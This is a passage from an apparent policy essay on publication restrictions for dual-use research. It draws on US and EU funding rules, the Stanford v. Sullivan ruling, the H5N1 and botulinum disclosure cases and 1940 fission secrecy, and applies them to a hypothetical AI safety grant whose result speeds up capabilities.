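The policy is far more lenient towards computational research than laboratory research. Purely computational work "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", even if the researchers build software that designs new forms of biological agents. An entity of concern is a country, foreign institution or individual on the list due in November. The ordinary rules apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent that the software designed.

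Read literally, the sentence exempts computational work from the ban but leaves unclear whether that work still needs review. Both definitions suggest it doesn't, because they require research "with a biological agent", and a file of predicted sequences probably isn't one. If so, a federally funded group could train a model that designs pathogens and release its weights without writing a risk mitigation plan, as long as nobody on the project intended to make the pathogens it designed. The group's university would still have the general duty not to release information that compromises national security.

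The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy alludes to the dangers of AI but does not call for a ban on using it in hazardous projects. The policy does not apply to most entangled results, such as a method that keeps AI agents on task, because they involve no biology.

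The exemption is easy to defend if the dangerous step is making the organism, which takes a laboratory and skill. It is harder to defend if the main obstacle is getting a good design, because a design can spread to laboratories that take no federal money and couldn't have produced it themselves.

### The defence clause and its exception

Defence contracts start from the opposite presumption. Under *252.204-7000 Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), a contractor may not give anyone outside its organisation any unclassified information about the contract or a related programme without prior written approval from the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract. The clause sets no test of harm, so it covers delivery schedules as well as training methods, and the officer can refuse without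 identifying a danger.

The contractor must ask for approval at least ten business days before the proposed release and state what it wants to release, in what medium and for what purpose. The earlier version required 45 days, according to a 2013 rule reproduced by Justia (2013). The shorter period does not guarantee a faster answer, because the clause sets no deadline for the officer to respond and silence does not count as approval.

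Subcontractors must send their requests through the main contractor. If the imagined laboratory were a subcontractor to a defence company that also builds AI agents, the company would read about the new training method before the government and well before any outside safety group.

Information that is already public needs no approval. Nor do results of fundamental research, but a project qualifies for that exception only if three things are true:

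- it involves no "covered defense information";
- the government, the contractor and the people doing the research have scoped and negotiated it as fundamental research;
- the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research under NSDD-189.

The written determination dates from the 2013 rule, which dropped an earlier requirement for certification by the contracting component. Two respondents had asked for the determination to be made at the proposal stage when universities take part, and the department agreed. The timing matters because a university needs to know whether a project is open before assigning a doctoral student to it. Without a written determination, a professor who believes her work is fundamental research still needs approval for every talk.

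The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 40* currently defines covered defense information to include unclassified technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to controls on its release. "Technical information" expressly includes source code and executable code. Material that the contractor itself develops in support of the contract can also qualify, so a project that began with nothing sensitive might produce something that ends the exception. Information lawfully available to the public without restrictions does not count as controlled technical information.

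*Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, from the compliance office of the University of Texas at El Paso, describes the clause as boilerplate at many defence agencies and a continuing problem for universities. The document treats a project as restricted if it involves covered defense information and the contracting officer has not confirmed in writing that the work is fundamental research. The clause itself is stricter, because it requires the officer's determination even when a project involves no covered defense information.

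A university should check the text in its own contract, because the Department of Defense is rewriting its procurement rules. It has been doing so through class deviations, instructions that let contracting officers depart from the published regulations. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026). The list in the department's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* includes a revision dated 3 February 2026 to Part 204, which prescribes this clause.

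The clause belongs to procurement contracts, so it affects AI researchers mainly when an agency chooses a contract over a grant. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has funded AI for decades, uses both. Its solicitations typically ask applicants whether they consider their work fundamental research, but DARPA decides. Researchers whose work is not fundamental research need permission before releasing it publicly. If DARPA agrees that a university's part of a project is fundamental research, the university can sometimes keep that part open even though the company leading the project accepts restrictions.

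None of this is a review for AI hazards. A contracting officer could approve a paper that greatly advances AI capabilities because it contains nothing militarily sensitive, or hold back a safety method because it came from a weapons programme.

### Horizon Europe's sensitive results

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has the kind of intermediate category that Imperiale found missing in the United States. Applicants assess their own proposals for security problems, and the European Commission can subject a proposal to security scrutiny before signing the grant. The scrutiny may lead to classification or to a security recommendation, which can limit the release of particular results without classifying them.

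The programme's model grant agreement makes that recommendation a contractual duty. Planned reports are labelled public, sensitive or classified. Where a recommendation restricts disclosure of sensitive information, the researchers may release that information only after the granting authority approves in writing, and the authority can reduce the grant if they break the rule. The approval clause covers only a specified part of the project, and the researchers know about it before they accept the money.

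Grantees must disseminate all other results as soon as feasible, subject to security rules, intellectual property and their legitimate interests. A group that plans to publish normally gives its project partners 15 days' notice, and a partner has 15 days to object if publication would significantly harm its own legitimate interests. A company can use this right to protect a patent, but the right isn't meant for partners who object because they think a paper would be bad for the world.

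Researchers can best identify sensitive results in advance when they know roughly what they will find, as they might in a project on protecting airports. In the imagined AI grant, nobody foresaw the entangled result until the fourteenth month. The model agreement also lets the parties identify information as sensitive in writing during the project, and they must then normally keep it confidential until five years after the final payment.

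### Stanford's challenge to an approval clause

In the United States, a public funder's approval clause must also comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government. Stanford University challenged one such clause in court and won.

In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH, announced a five-year artificial heart research project that would give two academic institutions about $1.5 million each. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for nearly two decades, submitted a proposal that October, in which Stanford objected to a confidentiality clause. The following June the institute sent Stanford a contract that still contained the clause. Stanford signed on the condition that the dispute be settled. After two months of talks the institute withdrew the contract, and a week later it awarded the work to St.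 Louis University Medical Center, which apparently had no objection to the clause.

The clause required researchers to give the government 45 days' notice before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researchers could file a written claim, which the same officer had 60 days to decide. That decision was final unless the researchers sued. A disputed paper could therefore be delayed for 105 days and still be blocked.

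The clause covered "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could lead people to wrong conclusions and so threaten public health or safety, and findings that might have adverse effects on the public or the agency. It also protected patients' personal details and proprietary information, and Stanford did not contest those protections.

In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), federal district judge Harold Greene held that the clause was a prior restraint, a power to stop speech before it happens. US courts presume such powers unconstitutional and allow them only in exceptional cases. It made no difference that the speech was scientific or that the delay might be temporary. The government conceded that it couldn't impose the same restraint on scientists it wasn't paying, so the deciding question was whether its funding made the restraint lawful.

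#### Why the money did not save the clause

Four months earlier, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had upheld a federal rule that barred staff at federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients as part of the funded programme. The Court upheld the rule because it limited what the programme did with public money, and the clinics' operators could still advocate abortion through separate activities.

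Greene thought Stanford's position was different. Oyer and his colleagues could not discuss their preliminary findings even on their own time or with money from Stanford or a private donor, and the ban might outlast the five-year contract if the government continued to regard the findings as unvalidated. He therefore thought the clause bound the researchers themselves and not just the project.

The government could argue that the clause covered only findings from the project it funded and left Oyer free to discuss his other work. Greene answered in a footnote that separating what an expert had learned on the project from what he already knew would require an intolerable inquiry into his thoughts. This reasoning is persuasive for a surgeon talking about a device he has studied for twenty years. It would be less persuasive for a clause limited to code and model weights, since a laboratory can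 usually establish which files a project produced.

His other reason came from *Rust* itself, where the Supreme Court had described universities as a traditional sphere of free expression in which the government may not attach vague or overly broad speech conditions to its funding. Greene found this clause plainly too vague. He asked when a finding becomes "validated", who decides that a conclusion is erroneous, how likely a threat to health has to be, and whether embarrassment counts as an adverse effect on an agency. The officer making these decisions did not have to be a scientist, and apparently wasn't one. Because the officer could block a paper over "any objections", even trivial ones, the stated criteria hardly limited the officer's power, and prudent researchers would publish only what the officer had cleared.

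The government argued that the clause protected patients, who might take false hope from early results. Greene replied that only twenty devices would be available, under strict control, and that officials had no authority "to regulate citizens' hopes". The government also argued that it could have restricted the scientists by hiring them as employees. Greene thought the same argument would apply to almost any publicly funded activity.

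Stanford lost its argument that no statute authorised the clause, because Greene held that the department's broad power to make contracts was enough. The clause was still unconstitutional, so a more explicit statute would not have made it valid.

Greene ordered the Secretary of Health and Human Services to award Stanford the contract without requiring official approval before the university published or discussed preliminary results. He could have ordered a new competition instead, but Stanford would clearly have kept the contract if not for the illegal clause. The government also agreed that a ruling for Stanford would not significantly injure St. Louis University, which had not begun human trials.

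### What later Supreme Court cases change

Greene had to apply a decision that was only four months old. The Supreme Court has ruled on speech conditions several times since, and those rulings support parts of his reasoning and weaken others.

In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Court explained *Rust* as a case in which the government had used private speakers to deliver its own message. Six years later, in *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez*, it struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws for their clients. Those lawyers spoke for their clients, not for the government. A scientist who reports an experiment does not speak for the government either, so these cases help a university that challenges an approval clause.

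In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court was more tolerant of vague wording. Congress had told the Endowment to consider "general standards of decency" when judging artists' applications. The Court accepted that these words might be too vague for a criminal law, but held that imprecision matters less when the government is acting as a patron. An agency could use *Finley* to defend loosely worded criteria in an AI safety grant. The comparison is imperfect because the Endowment was choosing what to support, whereas the contracting officer in the Stanford case could suppress findings after the work was done.

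The most important later case is probably *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required organisations that took federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement. It distinguished conditions that define what a federal programme will pay for, which are generally lawful, from conditions that let the government use the money to control speech outside the programme. It also admitted that the line is not always clear.

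Publication clauses fall close to that line. If an agency pays for a study and restricts its results, the agency can argue that it is defining its programme. If it demands to review everything the laboratory writes about AI agents, including privately funded work, it is using the grant to control other speech. The duty in the U.S. Government policy to avoid releasing information that compromises national security could raise this problem because it applies to institutions, not only to their federally funded projects. The duty to tell an agency about research funded by other sponsors is easier to defend because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing the results.

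In 2020, in a second decision in the same dispute, the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even when they are affiliated with American ones. A US agency could therefore require a foreign laboratory to accept an approval clause that it might not be able to impose on Stanford.

None of these cases was about hazardous research, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a public AI funder's clause. A clause that allowed an officer to stop "results that could accelerate dangerous AI" would probably be among the most open to challenge, because it would raise all of Greene's questions again: which capabilities, accelerated by how much, with what probability, and in whose opinion. A clause that named particular capabilities, gave the decision to people with technical knowledge and ended automatically after a fixed period would resolve several of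 them, though it would still be a prior restraint. The biology policy shows that somewhat tighter drafting is possible. It lists the outcomes that matter and defines a potential outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", excluding those technically possible but highly unlikely. "Other information sharing management" has no such definition.

### How far the Stanford ruling reaches

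Greene's decision is a single ruling by a federal trial court. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it, and an agency could defend a similar clause anew in another court.

The facts also favoured Stanford. The government worried that early findings might be wrong, whereas a hazard review is concerned with findings that are right and that somebody will use. Greene could dismiss the risk of false hope among heart patients fairly easily, and he had no reason to decide how the law would treat a paper that explained how to cause mass casualties. An agency would surely argue that such a paper is one of the exceptional cases in which prior restraint is lawful. That argument would be much weaker for an entangled result, because the harm depends on what many other people later do with a more capable system.

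The ruling does not apply to private funders, because the First Amendment restrains only governments. A foundation can use the same clause that Greene struck down, including its 45- and 60-day periods and vague criteria, and a university that signs it is bound by contract. Private funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Thinking Machines, and the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists established in 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

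Private funders also have no general duty to publish the agreements their grantees sign. A call for proposals usually serves to attract applicants, while the agreement determines who controls a manuscript, so applicants shouldn't assume they will be free to publish just because the call lists no restrictions. They should see a draft agreement before they hire anyone, and check whether it covers code and trained models as well as papers.

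A US university that takes a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project can't rely on the First Amendment against the Institute, because it is a British public body. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities to respect freedom of expression, but allows proportionate restrictions for purposes that include national security.

AI developers supply some or all of the money for several of these funders, which creates another problem that Stanford never faced. Thinking Machines is itself a developer, and Business Today reported that OpenAI contributes to the Alignment Project. If a funder's reviewers work for a developer, a clause meant to slow the spread of capabilities may give that developer an early look at the grantee's method.

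Suppose five companies could use the withheld method, and each would have needed four months to rediscover it. If one of them reads the manuscript as a reviewer and uses the method at once, the average delay to developers falls from 4 months to 3.2. For withholding to break even, the share of safety researchers with immediate access must then rise from 67 to 73 per cent. If the reviewing company is the one most able to build on the method, the average understates the loss. A notice clause creates the same problem during its thirty days. The agreement can reduce the problem by requiring reviewers from outside the company and forbidding them to use or pass on what they read, but the university has to negotiate those terms before it signs.

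## Case reports from dual-use biology

American officials and scientists have tried several times to withhold unclassified findings in biology, but the best-known attempts did not rely on grant conditions. Either officials intervened after journals had received the manuscripts, or the researchers decided for themselves what to leave out. These cases show how publication control works when nobody has agreed beforehand who may read a restricted result.

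The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the US government created in 2005 to advise on risky life-science research, did much of the reviewing. The board can recommend that a journal omit material, but it cannot forbid publication.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely passes between people but kills many of those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2011 two groups, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, independently produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

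An institute within NIH had funded both groups to find out what would make the virus more transmissible, and the answer alarmed the government. Because the institute had asked the question, it could have discussed publication with the researchers before either group began. The foundation in the imagined AI grant could not have done this, because nobody expected the training method.

#### Redaction without a way to share

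Fouchier had already announced his results at a meeting in Malta. Both groups submitted their papers in October 2011, one to *Science* and the other to *Nature* (NSABB press statement, 2012). In December the NSABB advised the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments, the first time it had given such advice.

The editors agreed to consider this only if flu researchers and public health officials who needed the full results could get them another way. US officials set out to build a secure system for approved readers, but still did not have one when the board asked about it in March 2012. That November, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) still described the choice as "binary": researchers could publish openly, or the government could severely restrict the information, for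 instance by classifying it.

The board said many of the obstacles were legal, and export control was probably one of them. The National Academies recorded that the risk of losing the fundamental research exclusion came up during the dispute. A redacted paper with a private distribution list might therefore have required licences to reach laboratories in the countries where H5N1 was circulating, which needed it most urgently.

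#### The reversal

A WHO technical meeting in February 2012 advised full publication of both papers, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported. The authors revised their manuscripts, and at the end of March the board met again, heard from them and received a classified security briefing. It then voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It supported Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, subject to scientific clarifications.

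NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority and minority views. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's paper described viruses with both properties. The majority also expected the findings to improve surveillance of wild viruses and decisions about vaccines. The minority replied that surveillance systems were too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread, and that attention to laboratory mutations might distract from more important natural ones.

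The majority also worried about how other countries would react if the United States appeared to be withholding information useful to public health. Pandemic preparation relies on countries sharing what they know, and a restriction might make others less willing to do so. The earlier break-even calculation leaves out this risk. In AI, a safety group left off an access list might similarly stop sending its unpublished work to the groups on it.

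All eighteen voting members still agreed that a way to share sensitive results with selected readers was critically needed. The lack of one had helped turn a proposal for partial release into a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

#### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw an export licence as their only instrument, according to slides that UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, made available. He was sending his paper from the Netherlands to an American journal, so the government could treat submission as an export. Many scientists called the licence requirement censorship.

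The licence requirement covered applied research but not fundamental research, a distinction that also matters in US export law. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. *Science* published the paper that June.

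Erasmus then took the government to court over whether it could demand a licence. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government, and CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies would now need a licence too. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling, finding that the lower court should not have taken the case because Fouchier had already applied for the licence and received it. After more than three years, Dutch scientists still did not know whether the government had been entitled to demand one.

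A researcher under an approval clause could end up in much the same position. If she complies and the funder eventually consents, she can publish but may have no live dispute through which to challenge the clause, and the next grantee then faces it too.

#### How much defensive work waited

About eight months passed between the submission of Fouchier's paper and its publication. Peer review and revision would have taken some of that time anyway, so the dispute over publication delayed readers who had no other access by at most eight months. Some readers waited less, because specialists at the WHO meeting saw unpublished data in February.

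The board was divided over whether health agencies could use the findings to watch for dangerous strains. If they could, the delay lost them several months. If surveillance was as weak as the minority believed, the delay did little harm, but publication also offered little protection to weigh against the risk of misuse. Nobody appears to have measured which was true.

In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to work on how H5N1 spreads between mammals, which they later extended. The halt may have held up more research than the argument over the papers did, because it stopped new experiments, while the argument only delayed publication of experiments the two groups had already finished.

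Two laboratories using different methods reached similar results at nearly the same time, so suppressing one paper would have done little to keep the knowledge from other expert groups. This doesn't mean that a terrorist group could have matched them, because both were among the world's leading flu laboratories and the same agency had paid them to answer the same question.

### The botulinum "type H" report

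In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported a new strain of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. The toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and the researchers believed that no existing antitoxin worked against the new form, which they called type H. They published their discovery but chose to leave out the genetic information.

This was the most defensible kind of restricted release, because the researchers withheld a specific piece of information, gave their reason, and told everyone else that the danger existed. But their reason turned out to be wrong. According to the National Academies, researchers determined only later that available antitoxins could block the toxin.

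To establish that, a laboratory had to obtain the strain and test antitoxins against the toxin itself. Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did so and reported in 2015 that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin completely. With the genetic sequence, outsiders could also have compared the new toxin with known ones and guessed which treatment to try. The discoverers withheld the sequence, which made it harder for others to check the belief that was the reason for the secrecy.

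Less than two years passed between the announcement and the 2015 report. Moving a dangerous organism between laboratories, testing it and writing up the results would have taken part of that time under any policy, so it is unclear how many months the secrecy added. The case does suggest that the discoverers could have done better by immediately sending the strain and the sequence to laboratories able to test treatments, and making wider release depend on the results. The NSABB had made a similar suggestion for influenza the year before, writing that a delay might be appropriate until countermeasures were ready and widely available.

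### The milk-supply model

The closest parallel to AI research is a paper that involved no laboratory work, a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted it in 2005. Reporters already had an advance copy when a senior official at the US Department of Health and Human Services wrote to the journal with concerns. The journal delayed publication and extended the reporters' embargo. After a meeting with officials, the governing council of the National Academy of Sciences decided to publish the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts.

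Officials had few options by that stage. They could ask the journal to delay publication, but copies were already circulating, and the text of a modelling paper contains most of what a hostile reader would want. There was no strain to secure, and there was no list of dairy companies and food regulators who could have received the analysis early and used the delay to add safeguards.

Openness seems to have helped. Some observers told the National Academies that technical information that emerged later made the botulinum paper look less useful for misuse than people had feared. They argued that this information would not have come to light if only a narrow group had been able to read the paper.

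Imperiale and Relman thought the milk paper was important because it represented a growing kind of research, based on theory, large datasets and data mining. Such work usually begins in places that biosafety committees don't oversee, among people who have never dealt with biosafety rules. Most AI laboratories also lack this oversight and experience.

### How funders gained a say, and over what

The US government issued its first general DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review of the H5N1 papers. The policy required agencies to search the life-science research they funded for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven types of experimental effect. They then assessed whether each matching project was DURC.

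The risk mitigation plan let the agency influence a paper's content, timing and possibly its audience while the research was still under way. If NIH had used such a plan with Fouchier and Kawaoka from the start, it could have agreed with them on how much detail to include and looked for suitable readers before either group had a manuscript. The health department also added its own review, before funding, of the riskiest flu studies, those likely to produce strains that spread through the air between mammals.

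The 2014 policy, which took effect in September 2015, moved much of the screening to universities.

#### A list both too broad and too narrow

Critics told the National Academies that the list of agents and experiments could cover projects that posed no serious danger and miss dangerous ones that used unlisted organisms. Imperiale asked about synthetic biology, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population) and "technologies that we haven't thought of yet".

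The milk paper would have fallen outside the 2014 policy, even though botulinum toxin was on the policy's list in any quantity. The policy covered only research that directly involved a listed agent, and a model of contaminated milk involves none. The government had considered including computer-based experiments. In the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), officials reported that two comments favoured this and two others asked for more guidance if it happened. Eleven comments supported the proposed overall scope or a narrower one, and seven supported a wider one. The government kept the list of 15 agents because many institutions had never done such reviews and would find a defined list easier to apply.

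That was a reasonable choice for a university committee starting from nothing, but it left out computational work, most of which the July 2026 policy still treats leniently.

#### The 2024 policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader replacement that brought DURC and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential under one process. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The July 2026 policy came more than ten months after that deadline.

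After universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 rules, many of the people responsible for applying them still did not understand them. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) analysed a two-day workshop held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*. The participants supported the policy's aims but complained of undefined terms and a lack of federal guidance on what a risk mitigation plan should contain. They expected universities reading the same text to reach different conclusions about the same kind of project. Some feared that research would move to places with weaker oversight.

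The organisers invited participants through professional networks, and the policy had not yet come into force, so the workshop shows what practitioners expected rather than how the rules worked. Still, the participants' job was to apply such policies. A foundation that writes "results with significant capability implications" into an AI grant would be asking professors to make a similar judgement for the first time.

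### The review record

By 2017 the NSABB had reviewed six manuscripts, all between 2005 and 2012. One described the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The board approved publication and suggested changes to the text, and *Science* published the paper without those changes. The H5N1 papers were the first for which the board advised redaction, and it withdrew that advice within four months.

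RAND's working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) cites an argument that the government consulted the board too rarely and that the board has not helped researchers with individual experiments since the H5N1 dispute. An NIH official told the National Academies that a worried author could still email the agency, and the manuscript might pass through several internal committees and perhaps reach the board. She acknowledged that the process was not transparent.

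Journals have recorded equally few interventions. Campbell said that *Nature* had sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none of them because of risk. The National Academies also cited two surveys. In the first, published in 2011, about 12 of the 155 journals that responded had a written dual-use policy. In the second, a year later, 11 of 127 chief editors had experience of biosecurity review. None reported refusing a paper on those grounds, although three quarters agreed that editors had a duty to consider the risks.

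Dangerous papers may be rare, or editors may fail to recognise them. The figures don't show which, and nobody collects data across journals on papers rejected or changed for security reasons. The counts also exclude anything that researchers leave out before submission, as the discoverers of type H did. A funder therefore can't cite the six papers at *Nature* as proof that review is unnecessary, or promise that review will find much.

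#### Nature's objections and Imperiale's answer

Campbell asked who would hold redacted data and who would choose its readers, and the government ran into the same practical problems when it tried to build such a system. He also warned that young researchers may avoid a subject if they do not know whether they will be able to publish and get credit. This would be a serious problem for AI safety, where a doctoral student may have only two or three papers to show an employer.

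Imperiale argued that funders, rather than journals, should identify risky projects at the start. Once a project is finished, a researcher's career depends on publishing it, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to let it through.

The H5N1 papers fit Imperiale's argument well because the funder knew which virus the groups would study and what change they were looking for. The argument applies poorly to the type H strain, which a public health laboratory found in nature, because no reviewer of a proposal could have planned for its discovery. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, also told the National Academies that few practising scientists had the background to assess such research, and moving the decision from editors to funders does not by itself produce better-qualified reviewers.

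### What an AI funder can use

*Early review.* Under the RAND framework, researchers would complete a short assessment with the proposal, a second within eight weeks of the start or at the latest by the midpoint, and both again at the end. Researchers whose project has no apparent hazard need to answer only one question at the first stage. If the imagined AI grant ran for two years, the first two assessments would come before the discovery in month fourteen, and the final round ten months after it. An AI grant would therefore also need to require researchers to tell the funder when an unexpected capability gain appears.

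American officials started looking for a way to share the H5N1 papers after the board had advised redaction, and eleven months later they still had not found one. A foundation could prepare an access list before it pays any money, naming who will hold restricted results, which groups are approved first and how others can be added. Imperiale and Relman suggested that scientific societies might run such a system for biology, which would at least keep the decision away from a funder's own staff. The export problem would remain if the agreement took away the researchers' freedom to publish.

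The NSABB included virologists, public health experts and former security officials, and it still split 12 to 6 over what one manuscript enabled. A grant agreement therefore needs a voting rule and a deadline as well as qualified reviewers. The NSABB could ask for a classified briefing on threats, but an AI panel would need to know what companies have already discovered and kept secret. Most of the people who know this work for those companies and would gain from reading the manuscript.

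The biological criteria for restriction transfer less well to AI. In its November 2012 report, the NSABB proposed four signs that an influenza result might call for restricted release, though it did not require a result to meet all four.

| Sign | H5N1 papers in 2012 | Training method in the imagined AI grant |
|---|---|---|
| The result creates a risk of substantial harm to whole populations | The board disagreed about Fouchier's paper | Only through systems that developers might later build |
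| The harm could come soon | The board disagreed | Companies could use the method soon, but when harm might follow is unknown |
| Countermeasures are missing or weak | Yes, for a widespread outbreak | Unclear, because no agreed countermeasure to a more capable agent exists |
| Misuse needs little extra information and only accessible skills and materials | The board disagreed | Yes for a large AI company, less so for others |

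These criteria would probably allow the training method to be published without restriction, even if it accelerated the whole field. The criteria concern whether someone could use a paper to make a weapon, whereas the worry about an entangled result is that it will make many companies somewhat more capable.

A short list of dangerous subjects would not solve this. Biologists could start with 15 agents because governments already knew which organisms cause severe disease. AI has no equivalent list of dangerous methods, since the same change in training may improve a coding assistant, a laboratory robot or an automated hacker. A list of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, would also miss the imagined method, because it improves an agent's performance on long tasks in general.

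In biology, authorities can also control physical materials after a paper is published. Someone who read the H5N1 papers still needed a suitable laboratory and technical skills that the papers did not teach, and a laboratory that wanted to study type H had to obtain the strain. AI developers need computer chips, but the companies most likely to use a new training method already own them. If researchers release their code and model weights with the paper, anyone with enough computing power has a working version of the method.

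## Case reports from nuclear physics, cryptography and classified research

The physicists who tried to keep research on uranium fission secret in 1939 planned who would read the withheld results and how the authors would get credit. American officials had not settled either question when they sought to redact the H5N1 papers. The physicists' plan still failed because one laboratory refused to join.

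### The fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, led the attempt to keep fission research out of print. Physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and Szilard feared that each split would release more neutrons and set off a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

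By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a detailed plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, joined the scheme. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office. Two leading British physicists offered their support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority, and asked Tate to hold the Columbia group's papers.

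The scheme still needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already reported that fission releases neutrons. Joliot believed in open science and doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany. He also needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. As far as he knew, the request came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and Fermi had recently written to him without mentioning secrecy. A news report had also wrongly suggested that Americans had published the key result.

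Joliot chose to publish, and his group's estimate of the number of neutrons per fission appeared in April. According to Weart, it set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

#### Censorship without a government order

The American government still declined to impose secrecy a year later. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Szilard had already started censoring his own work. Tate (1940) acknowledged Szilard's paper on a chain reaction in uranium and carbon on 14 February, and Szilard asked the journal to delay printing it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

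Szilard recognised that not publishing was a lot to ask of a young physicist. He proposed a special fund to supplement the salaries of people who agreed not to publish and had not yet made their names. An AI funder could similarly extend the fellowship of a student whose paper it delays.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin finally made the system work. He proposed a censorship committee in April 1940, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's public account of the bomb project. In June he began writing to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee mailed each paper to experts, cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually,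 with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Germany was defeating France at the time, and even physicists who had opposed secrecy accepted it. Breit's committee also needed only a few journals to cooperate. AI researchers can post a paper online without an editor, so a similar committee would have to win over the researchers themselves.

One important paper was still published. Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported in the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* that they had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They hadn't seen the connection with fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had just described the full route in a paper that Szilard persuaded him to withhold, but Turner hadn't realised that this route was the easiest way to make a bomb. None of the three physicists could have reliably warned a funder about his own work.

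#### Did secrecy mislead the German project?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons for graphite to work as a moderator. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, persuaded him to keep it secret.

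German physicists later measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war by correcting the mistake.

Other historians give the measurement less weight. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle recognised that boron impurities could explain the poor result, and according to Mark Walker, the German army rejected purified graphite because heavy water from Norway looked cheaper. If so, access to the American figure might have made little difference. Germany also never committed nearly as much money and industry as the United States put into its bomb.

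Even on Weart's account, secrecy had a drawback. The French physicists who escaped to Britain also favoured heavy water, and British researchers followed their lead. Weart thinks the American measurement could have redirected them too. Restricting publication can deprive allies who don't receive the papers, as well as rivals, of outside error-checking.

#### What silence gave away

Early in 1939 Szilard learned of a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot's experiments were secret, and guessed that they concerned fission. Joliot was indeed working on fission by then, but the telegram probably referred to something else, since he had not begun his fission experiments when its recipient left Paris.

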